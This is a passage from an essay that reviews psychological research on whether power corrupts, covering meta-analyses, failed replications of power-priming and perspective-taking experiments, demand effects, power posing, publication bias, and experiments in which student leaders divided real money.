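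A more serious difficulty for Acton's claim is that "disinhibited behavior" includes both good and bad conduct. Sabey links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment, and compares it to caffeine, which strengthens whatever is already there. Strong support for the theory is therefore not strong support for the idea that power corrupts.

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separated the good conduct from the bad. They combined 261 effects from 154 studies in Chinese and English and asked four psychology researchers to sort 61 kinds of behavior into approach and inhibition, each with a positive and a negative form. Here are the correlations with power:

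| Behavior | Examples | *r* | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive approach | Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Selfish or aggressive approach | Dishonesty, aggression, self-serving choices | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Helping | Altruism, donations, support for others | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.004 |
| Passive inhibition | Silence, withdrawal, compliance | −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.16 |

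Wei and Jiao corrected these figures for measurement error. Imprecise questionnaires make two things look less closely related than they are, and the correction estimates how closely related they would look with perfect measures. Before correction, the figures were 0.18 for constructive approach, −0.06 for helping and −0.19 for passive inhibition. Wei and Jiao report 0.11 for selfish or aggressive approach, but this is hard to reconcile with their average of 0.17 for all approach behavior. The 0.11 may be a misprint, since a figure near 0.16 would fit.

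### What a correlation of 0.19 means

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other. An *r* of 0.19 gives 0.19² = 0.036, so differences in power account for less than 4 percent of the variation in selfish or aggressive behavior.

With an *r* of 0.19, the more powerful of two randomly chosen people would also be the more selfish in 56 pairs out of 100, where 50 would mean no relationship. This assumes that power and selfishness both follow bell curves, in which case the proportion is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. The same calculation gives 57 pairs in 100 for constructive behavior and 48 for helping.

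Two people picked at random often have similar amounts of power, so the difference in behaviour is larger between bosses and subordinates. If the two groups are equal in size, a correlation (*r*) of 0.19 corresponds to a standardized difference (*d*) of about 0.39, and a random boss would behave more selfishly than a random subordinate about 61 percent of the time. That is too small a difference to judge any particular boss by, but it could mean a lot of extra misconduct across thousands of workplaces if power causes the selfishness. The correlation could also arise because selfish people are better at getting promoted.

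The correlation between power and selfish or aggressive behavior also varies widely around the average. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation ranges from −0.17 to 0.51 across the middle 80 percent of situations. The negative values mean that in some settings, people with more power behave less selfishly or aggressively than people with less.

Most of this evidence concerns the sense of power. Feeling powerful had a correlation of 0.23 with approach behavior of all kinds, compared with 0.09 for structural power, such as rank or being a chief executive. Part of the gap may come from questionnaires in which people rate both their own power and their own behavior, because someone with a high opinion of themselves may score high on both. Only five samples related structural power to inhibition, and in those, people with more power were slightly more inhibited (*r* = 0.09), although the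 theory predicts the opposite. Inhibition here includes helping as well as silence, so these people were not necessarily more timid.

The results for helping are the least settled. The W. P. Carey School of Business reports that people with power are more likely to help others, whereas Wei and Jiao found a slight tendency in the other direction that could be due to chance. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) also obtained estimates close to zero in their meta-analysis of temporary power, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*. One estimate, based on 105 effects, was −0.09 (interval −0.28 to 0.10) on a scale almost identical to *d*.

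Part of the difficulty is that helping requires both attention to other people, which the theory associates with a lack of power, and initiative, which it associates with power, so the two effects could cancel out. Wei and Jiao classed helping as a form of inhibition, but someone who steps in to defend a colleague is showing little inhibition.

Selfish and constructive behavior rise with power by about the same amount, helping barely changes, and the largest correlation is with less silence and withdrawal. If power mainly made people worse, selfish behavior should rise clearly more than constructive behavior, and helping should fall. The evidence that power makes people bolder is therefore better than the evidence that it makes them bad.

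## Do people with power stop seeing things from others' point of view?

Bold people can do harm without meaning to if they don't notice that others see a situation differently. Working out what another person sees, knows or feels is called *perspective-taking*. If power weakens it, a decent manager could start to treat people badly without becoming any greedier. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study that seemed to show that power does weaken it. Popular articles about power still often cite one of the experiments, in which people draw a letter on their own foreheads.

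### A letter, a message and some faces

In the first experiment, 57 students did the usual priming task of writing about having or lacking power, then drew a capital E on their foreheads as quickly as they could. An E that reads correctly from inside your own head looks backwards to anyone facing you. Of the students who had recalled having power, 33 percent drew it that way, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled lacking it.

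Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, which is large. But only about a dozen students drew the backwards E, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 14. The study also compared high power with low power, so writing about powerlessness might have made the low-power group unusually aware of onlookers while the high-power group stayed the same.

The next experiment tested whether people with power account for what others don't know. Forty-two students imagined going with a colleague to an expensive restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend, and having a bad time. The colleague then emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power expected the friend to find the message less sincere than did those who had recalled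 lacking power (average ratings of 3.74 and 4.84, *d* = 0.77). They seemed to forget that the friend did not know what they knew. A companion experiment found a result in the same direction.

In the last experiment, students judged the emotions on people's faces, and those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a control group. Everyone in that experiment was trying to read emotions, so a low score suggests that a student read them less well. But nobody asked the students in the first experiment to think about onlookers, so a backwards E shows at most that they didn't bother to. The abstract makes only this weaker claim about the E, describing "less of an inclination" to adopt another person's view. Popular accounts often make the stronger one. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience* says that powerful people "literally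 struggle" to see things from other perspectives.

In the correlational study, people who generally felt more powerful scored lower on perspective-taking. The correlation cannot show which came first, and rarely considering other people's views may well make a person feel more powerful.

### The attempts to repeat them

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people from 20 universities in the United States and Canada and from an online panel. They consulted Galinsky and Ena Inesi, two of the original authors, when designing the project. The average ratings were 3.75 after people recalled having power and 3.80 after they recalled lacking it, a difference of *d* = 0.03 (interval −0.04 to 0.10).

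If the original *d* of 0.77 were right, a random person from the low-power group would give a higher sincerity rating than a random person from the high-power group about 71 times in 100. Even at the top of the new, narrow interval, the figure would be only 53. The true effect of this writing task on answers to this question is therefore either zero or too small to matter.

The people who had recalled having power gave almost the same average rating in both studies, but the other group's average fell from 4.84 to 3.80. So the original result depended on about 21 students who, after writing about being powerless, were unusually good at allowing for the friend's ignorance. In a group that small, this could easily be luck.

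Participants in the larger study did up to ten tasks in about half an hour, but they were paying enough attention for a robust effect to appear. They produced a strong Stroop effect, meaning that they were slower to identify the color of a word's letters when the word named a different color. If carelessness had weakened the effect of power, those who wrote more about power should have shown a bigger effect, but they didn't.

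Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the letter E task, which Ebersole and colleagues did not use. They ran it in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain, reporting the results in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. The American online group's results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, but the other two groups' results did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

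The poster's abstract does not state which group's odds come first in the ratio, but the interval excludes an effect as large as the original 3.6 either way. Suppose that 12 percent of people who recalled lacking power draw a backwards E. If a ratio above 1 means that power increases backwards Es, the top of the interval corresponds to about 15 percent of people who recalled having power. If the ratio runs the other way, the interval allows at most about 20 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original study.

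The interval is compatible with a small effect of power in either direction on how people draw the letter, so it does not rule out an effect. It also overlaps slightly with the original interval, which began just under 1, and a true ratio of about 1.2 would fit both. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the online version of the task measured something different.

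FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed repeat of the restaurant experiment. The case for the faces experiment therefore still depends largely on its original result and on how much one trusts power priming in general.

### Hearing about someone else's pain

People can understand what someone feels without being moved by it. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied both responses in face-to-face conversations. They put 118 students into same-sex pairs of strangers, seated them about two feet apart and connected them to heart monitors. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about something in the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Beforehand, the students had rated their sense of power by responding to statements such as "I can get others to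 do what I want".

Listeners who felt less powerful felt more distress and compassion when the talker was more distressed, but listeners who felt more powerful did not. Milder stories don't explain the difference, because two coders who watched the recordings rated the stories told to the more powerful listeners as, if anything, more intense.

Van Kleef and colleagues found that powerful listeners noticed their partner's distress about as well as other listeners did. The correlation between the talker's distress and the listener's estimate of it was 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the rest. But the powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know their partner. When the researchers controlled for this interest, the less powerful listeners' emotional response to their partner's distress disappeared too, which suggests that the response had depended on wanting a connection.

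The heart recordings are consistent with this. As the talkers became more distressed, the powerful listeners' hearts showed more of a pattern that accompanies efforts to calm oneself. If the listeners were trying to calm themselves, they must have registered the distress.

This study is one of the few to test directly whether power-holders fail to notice feelings or fail to respond to them, but it is not conclusive. With about 59 listeners in each half, the true difference between the two correlations could be nearly 0.4, and both correlations are low, so neither half read their partners' feelings very well. The listeners rated their interest in their partner after the conversation, so feeling little compassion might have made them lose interest. The researchers also did not assign the students their sense of power, so a cooler temperament could explain both the sense of power and the lack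 of compassion.

### "Brain damage"

In 2014 the psychologists Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi tested whether power changes how the brain responds to other people's actions. When you watch someone perform an action, your own motor system becomes slightly more active, as if you were about to do it yourself. Psychologists call this *motor resonance*, and some think it helps people understand one another. Participants wrote about having or lacking power and then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. The researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how strongly each participant's motor system responded. The response was weaker in those who had written about having power.

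In 2017 The Atlantic covered this and related research under the headline "Power Causes Brain Damage". BBC Science Focus is more restrained, but it also presents the result as evidence that power changes brain regions linked to empathy.

Damage means a lasting loss of function, but the participants were healthy people who had spent a few minutes writing about a memory, and the experiment gave no reason to think the difference outlasted the mood. Everything that affects how people feel or think also affects their brain activity, so finding the difference in the brain doesn't make it deeper or more permanent than finding it in behavior. People could also respond less to a hand squeezing a ball, which involves no distress, and still understand their colleagues perfectly well.

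### Experiments that found the opposite

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009), in *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, ran four studies, with 76, 134, 96 and 157 participants. In the first, people interacted in high-power or low-power positions. The second primed power with words, and the third with memories. People with power read others more accurately, and feeling proud and respected helped to explain why. A neutral group did about as well as the people without power, so power seemed to improve accuracy, whereas it had seemed to reduce it in the 2006 faces experiment. The third study used the same sort of memory task as that experiment, so two teams using similar methods reached opposite conclusions. Doubts about priming apply to the 2006 result and to much of the 2009 evidence. Overbeck and Park's email experiment, which assigned people roles instead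 of priming them, also found an advantage for people with power.

In 2015 Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu published a meta-analysis of more than 90 studies of whether people higher in a hierarchy are better or worse at reading others. *Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Latu and colleagues, 2013) describes its results, which showed no clear overall advantage for either side. People given power in experiments remembered more of what others had said. People of higher social class scored better on standard tests of reading emotions, though class isn't the same as power, and education may help with tests of any kind. People with dominant personalities read others better if they were responsible and empathic, but tended to do worse if they were egoistic and aggressive.

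The main exception came from live conversations, in which people with power tended to be less accurate. Hall and colleagues explain that these results are hard to interpret because how well one person reads another depends partly on how clearly the other person communicates. In a 1968 study, members of a college sorority and "pledges", students hoping to join, described shapes to each other without showing them. The members understood the pledges better than the pledges understood the members. But outsiders who listened to the recordings also had trouble with the members' descriptions, so the pledges had understood less because the members had explained less clearly.

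That result suggests the problem was the members' descriptions, not the pledges' listening. Describing a shape well requires imagining what it is like not to see it, and the members apparently did less of that because they had less need to impress anyone. A test of how well people read others would not detect this failure.

Averages across people of different ranks could also hide a decline in emotion recognition caused by power. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese cite evidence in *Power and Social Information Processing* that extraverts who are good at recognizing emotions are more likely to emerge as leaders. If power then makes them worse at it, leaders could end up looking average. Keltner argues for roughly this sequence, according to BBC Science Focus. But experiments that assign power at random avoid this problem, and they do not show a consistent decline either.

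### Unable to look, or no reason to

A person may misjudge others because they can't take another point of view or because they see no reason to try. If power removes the ability, power-holders should do badly even when someone asks them to try, and giving them a reason to care should make little difference. If power removes only the motivation, they should do badly when accuracy doesn't matter to them and improve when it does.

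People with power still seem able to read others' emotions when asked to. In standard tests, researchers tell everyone to judge a face or a voice as accurately as possible, and across many studies people with power do no worse than others. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese also report that people who hold power illegitimately identify anger in others faster than people who hold it legitimately. People whose position is insecure have good reason to watch for anger, and they are evidently able to detect it.

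In three studies by Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011), people who cared more about others also tended to read emotions more accurately, and this link was stronger among people with power than among people without it. In one of the studies, encouraging people to care about others improved their judgment of a stranger's emotions only if they had also been made to feel powerful. We would expect this if power frees people to pursue the aims they already have, which may or may not include understanding others.

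Prompting powerful people to consider others seems to help as well. NYU Stern describes experiments in which leaders who understood other people's interests announced layoffs with more candor and sensitivity. Groups also shared more information and made more accurate decisions when they had one powerful member who focused on the others' perspectives. Joe Magee, who worked on both this research and the 2006 paper, suggested that organizations might gain more from reminding people in power to consider their employees than from flattening their hierarchies.

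The evidence therefore fits the idea that power-holders lack a reason to consider other people's perspectives much better than the idea that they lack the ability. However, the evidence that they *normally* neglect those perspectives is weaker than the evidence that they can take them. The E and sarcastic-message tests were meant to show whether people neglect others when nobody has asked them to pay attention, and neither result held up. The remaining evidence is mostly Van Kleef and colleagues' study of conversations, which measured power without assigning it. It is a reasonable guess, though not established, that power-holders are less inclined to consider others' perspectives. Kipnis's finding that supervisors with powers kept their distance from workers fits this guess.

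Even if people with power lack the inclination to see others' point of view rather than the ability, that is not obviously less worrying. A boss who couldn't understand a subordinate's distress might be excused for ignoring it, but the powerful listeners in Van Kleef's study seem to have understood their partners' distress about as well as anyone else and felt less about it. Reminders to consider others may work on a manager who wants to treat staff well, but they do little for someone who doesn't want to know how others feel and loses nothing by not knowing.

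Powerful people may also misread others partly because others hide their feelings from them. If accuracy depends on how openly people express themselves, a boss whose staff hide their fear and resentment will misjudge them, however willing or perceptive the boss is. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that people without power will be guarded in this way.

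## How well has research on power priming survived replication?

Neither the forehead result nor the restaurant result held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Both experiments began by asking participants to write for a few minutes about a time they had or lacked power, as did many experiments on risk, obedience, honesty and readiness to act. If the writing task doesn't make people feel powerful, or changes their behavior for some other reason, the findings on all these topics are in doubt, not just those on perspective-taking.

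### Why so many researchers use the writing task

Galinsky et al. introduced the task in 2003. It became one of the most common ways to induce power, according to *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017). In one set of 293 power experiments, 164 tried to evoke an experience of power, while 94 gave people some form of structural power.

Researchers like the task mostly because it takes a few minutes, raises few ethical problems and works online, where they can pay participants 50 cents each. Kipnis, by contrast, had to invent a company, its workers and their output. Many researchers also thought the task avoided a weakness of role assignment, which is that people appointed as boss may simply act as they think a boss should.

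Sturm and Antonakis argue that the writing task has much the same weakness. They imagine two participants making a decision related to power, one after writing about having power over somebody and the other after writing about what they did yesterday. The first participant probably knows what the experiment is about, and may act as powerful people are supposed to act, to be consistent with the essay. Writing about yesterday gives the second participant no reason to do this. If the first participant chooses more selfishly, the cause could be a sense of power or just a wish to be consistent.

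In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) asked participants at the end of one online experiment what they thought the hypothesis was. Among those still in the sample at that point, 10 of the 76 people who had written about power guessed it, compared with 1 of the 84 who had written about an ordinary interaction. Most people in the power group didn't guess it, or didn't say so, but almost all the correct guesses came from that group, and this kind of imbalance can make a demand effect look like an effect of power.

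Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) tested the worry more directly in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*. Their online study of 1,632 people, with real money at stake, compared priming with a method that gave people control over resources. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, the study's data page, reports that power had a small effect on a measure of risk-taking that had no consequences for participants, but no significant effect on two measures that did. We would expect this pattern from demand effects, since participants could describe themselves as daring without risking any money. It would also fit a real but weak feeling of boldness that disappears once people could lose money.

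### Did the task make anyone feel powerful?

Researchers usually check the task by asking raters how much power each essay describes, or by asking participants how much in charge they felt in the situation they remembered. Both checks measure power in the remembered situation, not how powerful the participant feels now. Sturm and Antonakis complain that such checks only confirm that people followed the instructions.

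The two checks can also give different results. In Cusack and colleagues' first experiment, raters saw a very large difference between the two groups' essays (*d* = 4.83), but the participants' own ratings of how much in charge they had felt differed by only 0.22, which was not significant. Earlier studies that asked this question immediately after the writing had found a difference of about 2.5. Cusack and colleagues asked it after a golf task, so the memory may have faded or the golf may have displaced it. If the effect can fade within a few minutes, the writing task is a weak basis for claims about people who have held power for years.

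In three preregistered studies of reputation, researchers asked participants how powerful they felt. The researchers expected power to make people worry less about their reputation, since others can't easily punish a powerful person for having a bad one. Each final sample had about 260 to 290 people, divided into high-power, low-power and neutral groups.

In the first study, which used the writing task online, people who had recalled having power felt no more powerful than the neutral group (4.50 and 4.52 on a seven-point scale). In the second, participants completed word fragments that Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall had used in their research on reading other people, and the groups' sense of power did not differ significantly. The scale in these studies may have measured how powerful people feel in general, so for the third study the researchers reworded it to ask about the present moment.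 They also asked for much more detail about the memory. The high-power group then felt more powerful than the neutral group (4.77 and 4.37, or a *d* of about 0.4), but the low-power group did not feel significantly less powerful. The high-power group still worried about its reputation as much as the other groups did.

Sturm and Antonakis proposed subtler primes, such as word puzzles, to avoid demand effects, but the second reputation study suggests that a prime can be too subtle to work.

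### The defense from ease of recall

Lammers and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the failures. They argue that the writing task works only on people who find it easy to remember having power. Someone who has to search hard for an example may conclude that they aren't powerful, and the task may then do nothing or even backfire.

In one of their experiments, 146 people said how quickly they would comply with a landlord who wanted them to move out. In another, 100 people rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Neither experiment found an overall effect of power. But among people who had found the recall easy, those who had written about having power said they would comply more slowly, and were more accepting of speeding, than those who had written about lacking it.

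The speeding result doesn't fit the explanation very well. If easy recall makes people feel more powerful, ease should matter most among people who recalled having power. But their acceptance of speeding rose by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in ease. The pattern came almost entirely from people who recalled lacking power, whose acceptance fell by 0.9 points for the same increase.

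A further experiment, on confidence, varied ease of recall directly by asking people for either two memories or eight, and Lammers and colleagues report that ease again made a difference. In the third reputation study, however, measured ease of recall did not affect whether the task changed people's sense of power. Ease may well matter for some outcomes, but researchers should use it to explain a failed replication only if they measured it.

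### The missing neutral group

The forehead experiment had no neutral group, so its result might have come from powerlessness rather than power. Many other experiments also lack a neutral group.

*Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) examined 399 studies from 153 articles. Of these studies, 64.4 percent compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. The researchers attributed the result to high power anyway in 52.5 percent of those, and to low power in only 6.2 percent. Another 71 studies compared high power with a neutral group, but only three compared low power with one.

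Schaerer and colleagues then ran an experiment with all three groups, in two samples of 900 people, and preregistered the second. Participants described a working relationship in which they had more power than the other person, less power or equal power. Half of them rated how likely they would be to speak first in situations such as a brainstorming meeting with that person. The other half rated how far they saw the person as a means to their own ends, for example by getting in touch mainly when they needed something. These are the averages on a seven-point scale:

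| Outcome | More power | Equal power | Less power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking first, sample 1 | 5.74 | 5.25 | 4.24 |
| Speaking first, sample 2 | 5.43 | 5.13 | 4.50 |
| Seeing the other as a means, sample 1 | 4.54 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Seeing the other as a means, sample 2 | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.55 |

In both samples, about two-thirds of the gap between the high-power and low-power groups in speaking first came from the low-power group holding back. Without a neutral group for comparison, researchers would probably have concluded that power makes people assertive. In the 2003 experiments by Galinsky et al., the low-power group behaved much like the neutral group, but those experiments were far smaller.

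The other outcome matters more for Acton's claim, because treating people as tools is close to what many people mean by corruption. People with more power saw their colleagues as tools more than equals did, but so did people with less power, to about the same degree. Researchers who compared only high and low power would have found no effect, while those who compared only high power with a neutral group would have attributed to power something that people with less power also did.

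Participants in the three groups described different relationships, so their answers may reflect real differences between those relationships rather than a psychological effect. An employee who says she contacts her boss mainly when she needs something may be reporting accurately.

Körner, Schütz and colleagues (2026), in *The Power to Care for Oneself*, report that power makes people kinder to themselves after a setback. Their first experiment still used the two-group design, comparing students who imagined having high or low power, so a difference between the groups could mean that powerlessness makes people harder on themselves. The paper does not depend on that one comparison, because Körner and colleagues also studied real managers and employees and preregistered the last two of their six main studies.

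### Originals and repeats

Researchers have now retested several other claims. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people who felt powerful were better at golf and darts. In 2009 Lammers, Stoker and Stapel distinguished *social power*, which is influence over others, from *personal power*, which is freedom from others' influence. They reported that both made people more willing to pursue rewards but had opposite effects on stereotyping. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated that experiment with more people.

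FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists one replication, by Boyce and colleagues, of a study on how power affects people who have mixed feelings about a decision. Joshi and Fast reported in 2013 that power reduces time discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait. Zhang and Smith questioned this in a 2018 commentary. Schaerer and colleagues' experiment also retested two earlier results, one by Gruenfeld and colleagues on seeing others as a means to an end and one by Magee and colleagues on speaking first.

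| Claim about power | Original | Later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves golf and darts | Burgmer and Englich: *d* = 0.71 and 0.73, 82 people in all | Cusack and colleagues: *d* = 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.22), 603 people | Little or no effect |
| Social and personal power both increase approach | Lammers, Stoker and Stapel: 113 people | Mayiwar and Lai: 295 people | Not replicated |
| Social and personal power have opposite effects on stereotyping | Same experiment | Same repeat | Partly replicated, with a much smaller effect |
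| Changes how people act on mixed feelings | *From Power to Inaction* | Boyce and colleagues | Failed |
| Reduces time discounting | Joshi and Fast | Zhang and Smith | In dispute |
| Makes people see others as a means | Gruenfeld and colleagues | Schaerer and colleagues: *d* = 0.71 and 0.67 against equals | Replicated, but lacking power did the same |
| Makes people speak first | Magee and colleagues | Schaerer and colleagues: *d* = 0.46 and 0.24 against equals | Replicated, in what people said they would do |
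| Reduces concern about reputation | A new prediction | Three preregistered studies | No effect |

In the two clear successes, participants described a relationship and then answered questions about that same relationship. For the golf and restaurant experiments to succeed, a memory of power had to affect an unrelated task. People may know how they behave towards their subordinates without becoming generally bolder or more self-centered when they remember having power.

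### Golf, darts and a disputed verdict

Cusack and colleagues closely copied the original golf task in their first two experiments. Students wrote for three minutes about having power or about an ordinary interaction, then took eight putts from 150 centimeters, with a piece of candy promised for each success. In the first experiment, the power group made 4.25 putts on average and the other group 4.05. These students were better putters than those in the original study, so Cusack and colleagues doubled the distance in the second experiment. The averages were then 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was statistically significant.

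In two online experiments, people traced a figure while seeing their movements in mirror image, and power made almost no difference to their performance. Because the experiments were online, an experimenter's manner could not have helped one group.

Cusack and colleagues pooled their results with the original ones and got a *d* of 0.19, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.38, so a small benefit is possible. But the difference in putting was largest in the experiment where the two groups' essays differed *least* in how much power they described. We would expect the reverse if feeling powerful improved putting. Cusack and colleagues suggest that writing about power may just be a little more engaging than writing about an ordinary conversation.

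The dispute over social and personal power is about what counts as a successful replication. Mayiwar and Lai found that neither kind of power increased approach compared with a neutral group. People who had recalled social power stereotyped less than those who had recalled personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the neutral one.

In a published reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers argued that these results largely supported theirs. They said the stereotyping result was weaker because the measure was unreliable, and that there was no effect on approach because the instructions had changed. Both explanations are reasonable, and a further experiment could test them. The researchers also counted it as a success that social and personal power again led to similar levels of approach. But the two groups would also be similar if neither kind of power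 had any effect, so this is very weak support.

In any case, the stereotyping result fits poorly with Acton's claim. He was writing about power over other people, and of the two kinds of power, that one was associated with less stereotyping.

### Diederik Stapel's papers

Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who co-authored the 2009 experiment, admitted in 2011 to fabricating data. Journals later retracted more than 50 of his papers. Stapel, Lammers and Galinsky also wrote a well-known 2010 paper on power and hypocrisy.

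Neither of the two power papers, both with Lammers as first author, appears to be among the retractions. In 2017 he and Galinsky still cited the 2010 paper as evidence and took their speeding question from it. In 2019 the original researchers defended the 2009 findings as genuine.

This doesn't prove that the data are sound, since co-authors have an interest in defending their work. The question now matters less for the 2009 paper, because Mayiwar and Lai collected new data from more people and found a much smaller effect. Readers who distrust the 2010 paper can set it aside and ask whether other evidence shows that power makes people dishonest.

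### Power posing

The best-known failure in this area used posture rather than a writing task. In a 2010 experiment with 42 participants, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held expansive poses for two minutes, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, felt more powerful and took more risks. They also reported that these people's testosterone rose and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell.

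In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated Dana Carney's power-posing study with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking, although people in expansive poses said they felt more powerful. The following year Carney publicly wrote that the effects were not real.

Later meta-analyses found that posture can change how people say they feel, but did not find reliable changes in hormones. Here too, many experiments had no neutral group. In those that did, much of the difference between expansive and hunched postures seems to have come from hunching making people feel worse, and expansive postures may do little more than standing normally.

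### Why do the averages look so much better?

*The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues, found the theory "well-supported" across hundreds of samples. That finding is hard to reconcile with the many failed replications.

Publication bias could explain much of the conflict. Cusack and colleagues estimated the effect of power on motor skill at a *d* of 0.09. If that is the true effect and many laboratories test it with 23 people in each group, as in the original darts experiment, only about 4 in 100 would find a significant benefit. Those few would report an average *d* of about 0.71, close to the 0.71 and 0.73 that Burgmer and Englich reported. Their results are what we would expect if other laboratories had left failures unpublished, though they don't prove it.

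Selective publication is less able to explain the results of the meta-analysis as a whole. Its samples average about 330 people, and at that size even a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant, so small correlations have a fair chance of being published. But the average sample size may be misleading if the meta-analysis combines a few very large surveys with many small experiments.

The *p*-values of published results also provide some direct evidence about selection. If an effect is real, many of the significant *p*-values should be very low, but if there is no effect and journals publish the lucky results, the significant *p*-values should be spread evenly. A test of this kind on the set of 293 experiments found signs of a real effect in those that compared high with low power and in those that had high-power, low-power and neutral groups. It found no such signs in experiments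 that compared only high power with a neutral group.

In that last set the average *d* was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the same comparison in experiments that also had a low-power group. Even 0.37 is probably too high, because the analysis ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, so random errors in opposite directions could not cancel out. With 40 people in each group and no true effect, the average would still be about 0.18.

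A direct replication of a priming experiment tests one manipulation and one outcome, while the meta-analysis also includes surveys in which people rate both their own power and their own feelings or behavior. Some of the correlations in those surveys may exist only because people describe themselves favorably on every question, as with Wei and Jiao's figures for felt power.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the failed replications are evidence about priming and very weak evidence about power. If a writing task doesn't make people feel more powerful, their behavior afterwards can't count against the theory. This is a good reason not to conclude from the failures that power has no effect. But it applies equally to the original experiments. If a task was too weak to produce an effect in 600 people, it was also too weak to produce a large effect in 40, so the early successes can't count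 as evidence for the theory either.

Cusack and colleagues also compared only the students whose answers suggested that the task had worked, meaning those in the power group who remembered feeling in charge and those in the other group who did not. These two groups differed greatly in how much power they remembered (4.45 and 2.30 on a five-point scale) but made a similar number of putts (4.35 and 3.95). This is a weak test, because choosing participants this way undoes the random assignment and left only 20 in each group. Still, it provides no evidence that a stronger manipulation would have reproduced the original result.

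The most useful evidence would be an average effect corrected for publication bias and limited to experiments that have a neutral group and measure real behavior. Neither the abstract of the 2025 meta-analysis nor the summary by the W. P. Carey School of Business gives a corrected figure. Without one, readers can reasonably believe that people who feel powerful also tend to feel better and act more freely, and give little weight to any claim about corruption that rests on a small priming experiment alone.

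## Do people with power behave more selfishly or dishonestly?

A writing task may not make people feel powerful, but researchers can avoid that problem by giving them real power over other people's money. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested Acton's dictum on business students in Switzerland, using versions of the dictator game, in which one player alone divides the money.

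### Dividing real money

For their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. The followers sat in the same room, but no leader knew which students were their own followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, and some had three options to choose from while others had four. These were the payments in points, with 100 points worth $5.60:

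| Option | Leader | A single follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw the word "default" but not the other labels. Compared with the default, the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained under either selfish option, so the group's total fell.

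In the researchers' statistical model, about 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly. The figure was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both. Leaders gained $2.80 from the selfish option and $8.40 from the very selfish one.

### What leaders said and what they did

In the second experiment, before appointing any leaders, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the students what a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81 percent said the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced these results before the game, so any demand effect should have made leaders behave better.

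The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. They all started with one follower and three options, and for 96 of them this never changed. The researchers randomly picked the other 72 to receive two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. Leaders earned an average of $59, and the highest earner made $98.

Only 7 of the 168 leaders had said that a responsible leader would choose the selfish option. Among the rest, 81 percent of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those with just one follower. So even the leaders with less power often fell short of the standard they had endorsed. A questionnaire about that standard would have missed how these students behaved when following it cost them money. Nobody in the comparison was powerless, since even the "low-power" leaders were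 dictators.

The gap between 81 and 53 percent somewhat overstates the effect of the extra power, because the two groups already differed a little in the first stage. The change over time is better evidence. In the group that gained power, the estimated chance of a leader choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent and then to 39 percent, while in the other group it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. The first rise, when leaders gained followers, was not quite statistically significant. Most of the increase came when they gained the very selfish option.

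Weeks before the game, the students had taken a personality test that included a measure of honesty. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their selfishness grew about as much as anyone else's when they gained power. This is evidence against the idea that power mainly reveals character, because the gap between honest and dishonest leaders should then have widened. However, a sample of 168 could easily miss a moderate difference.

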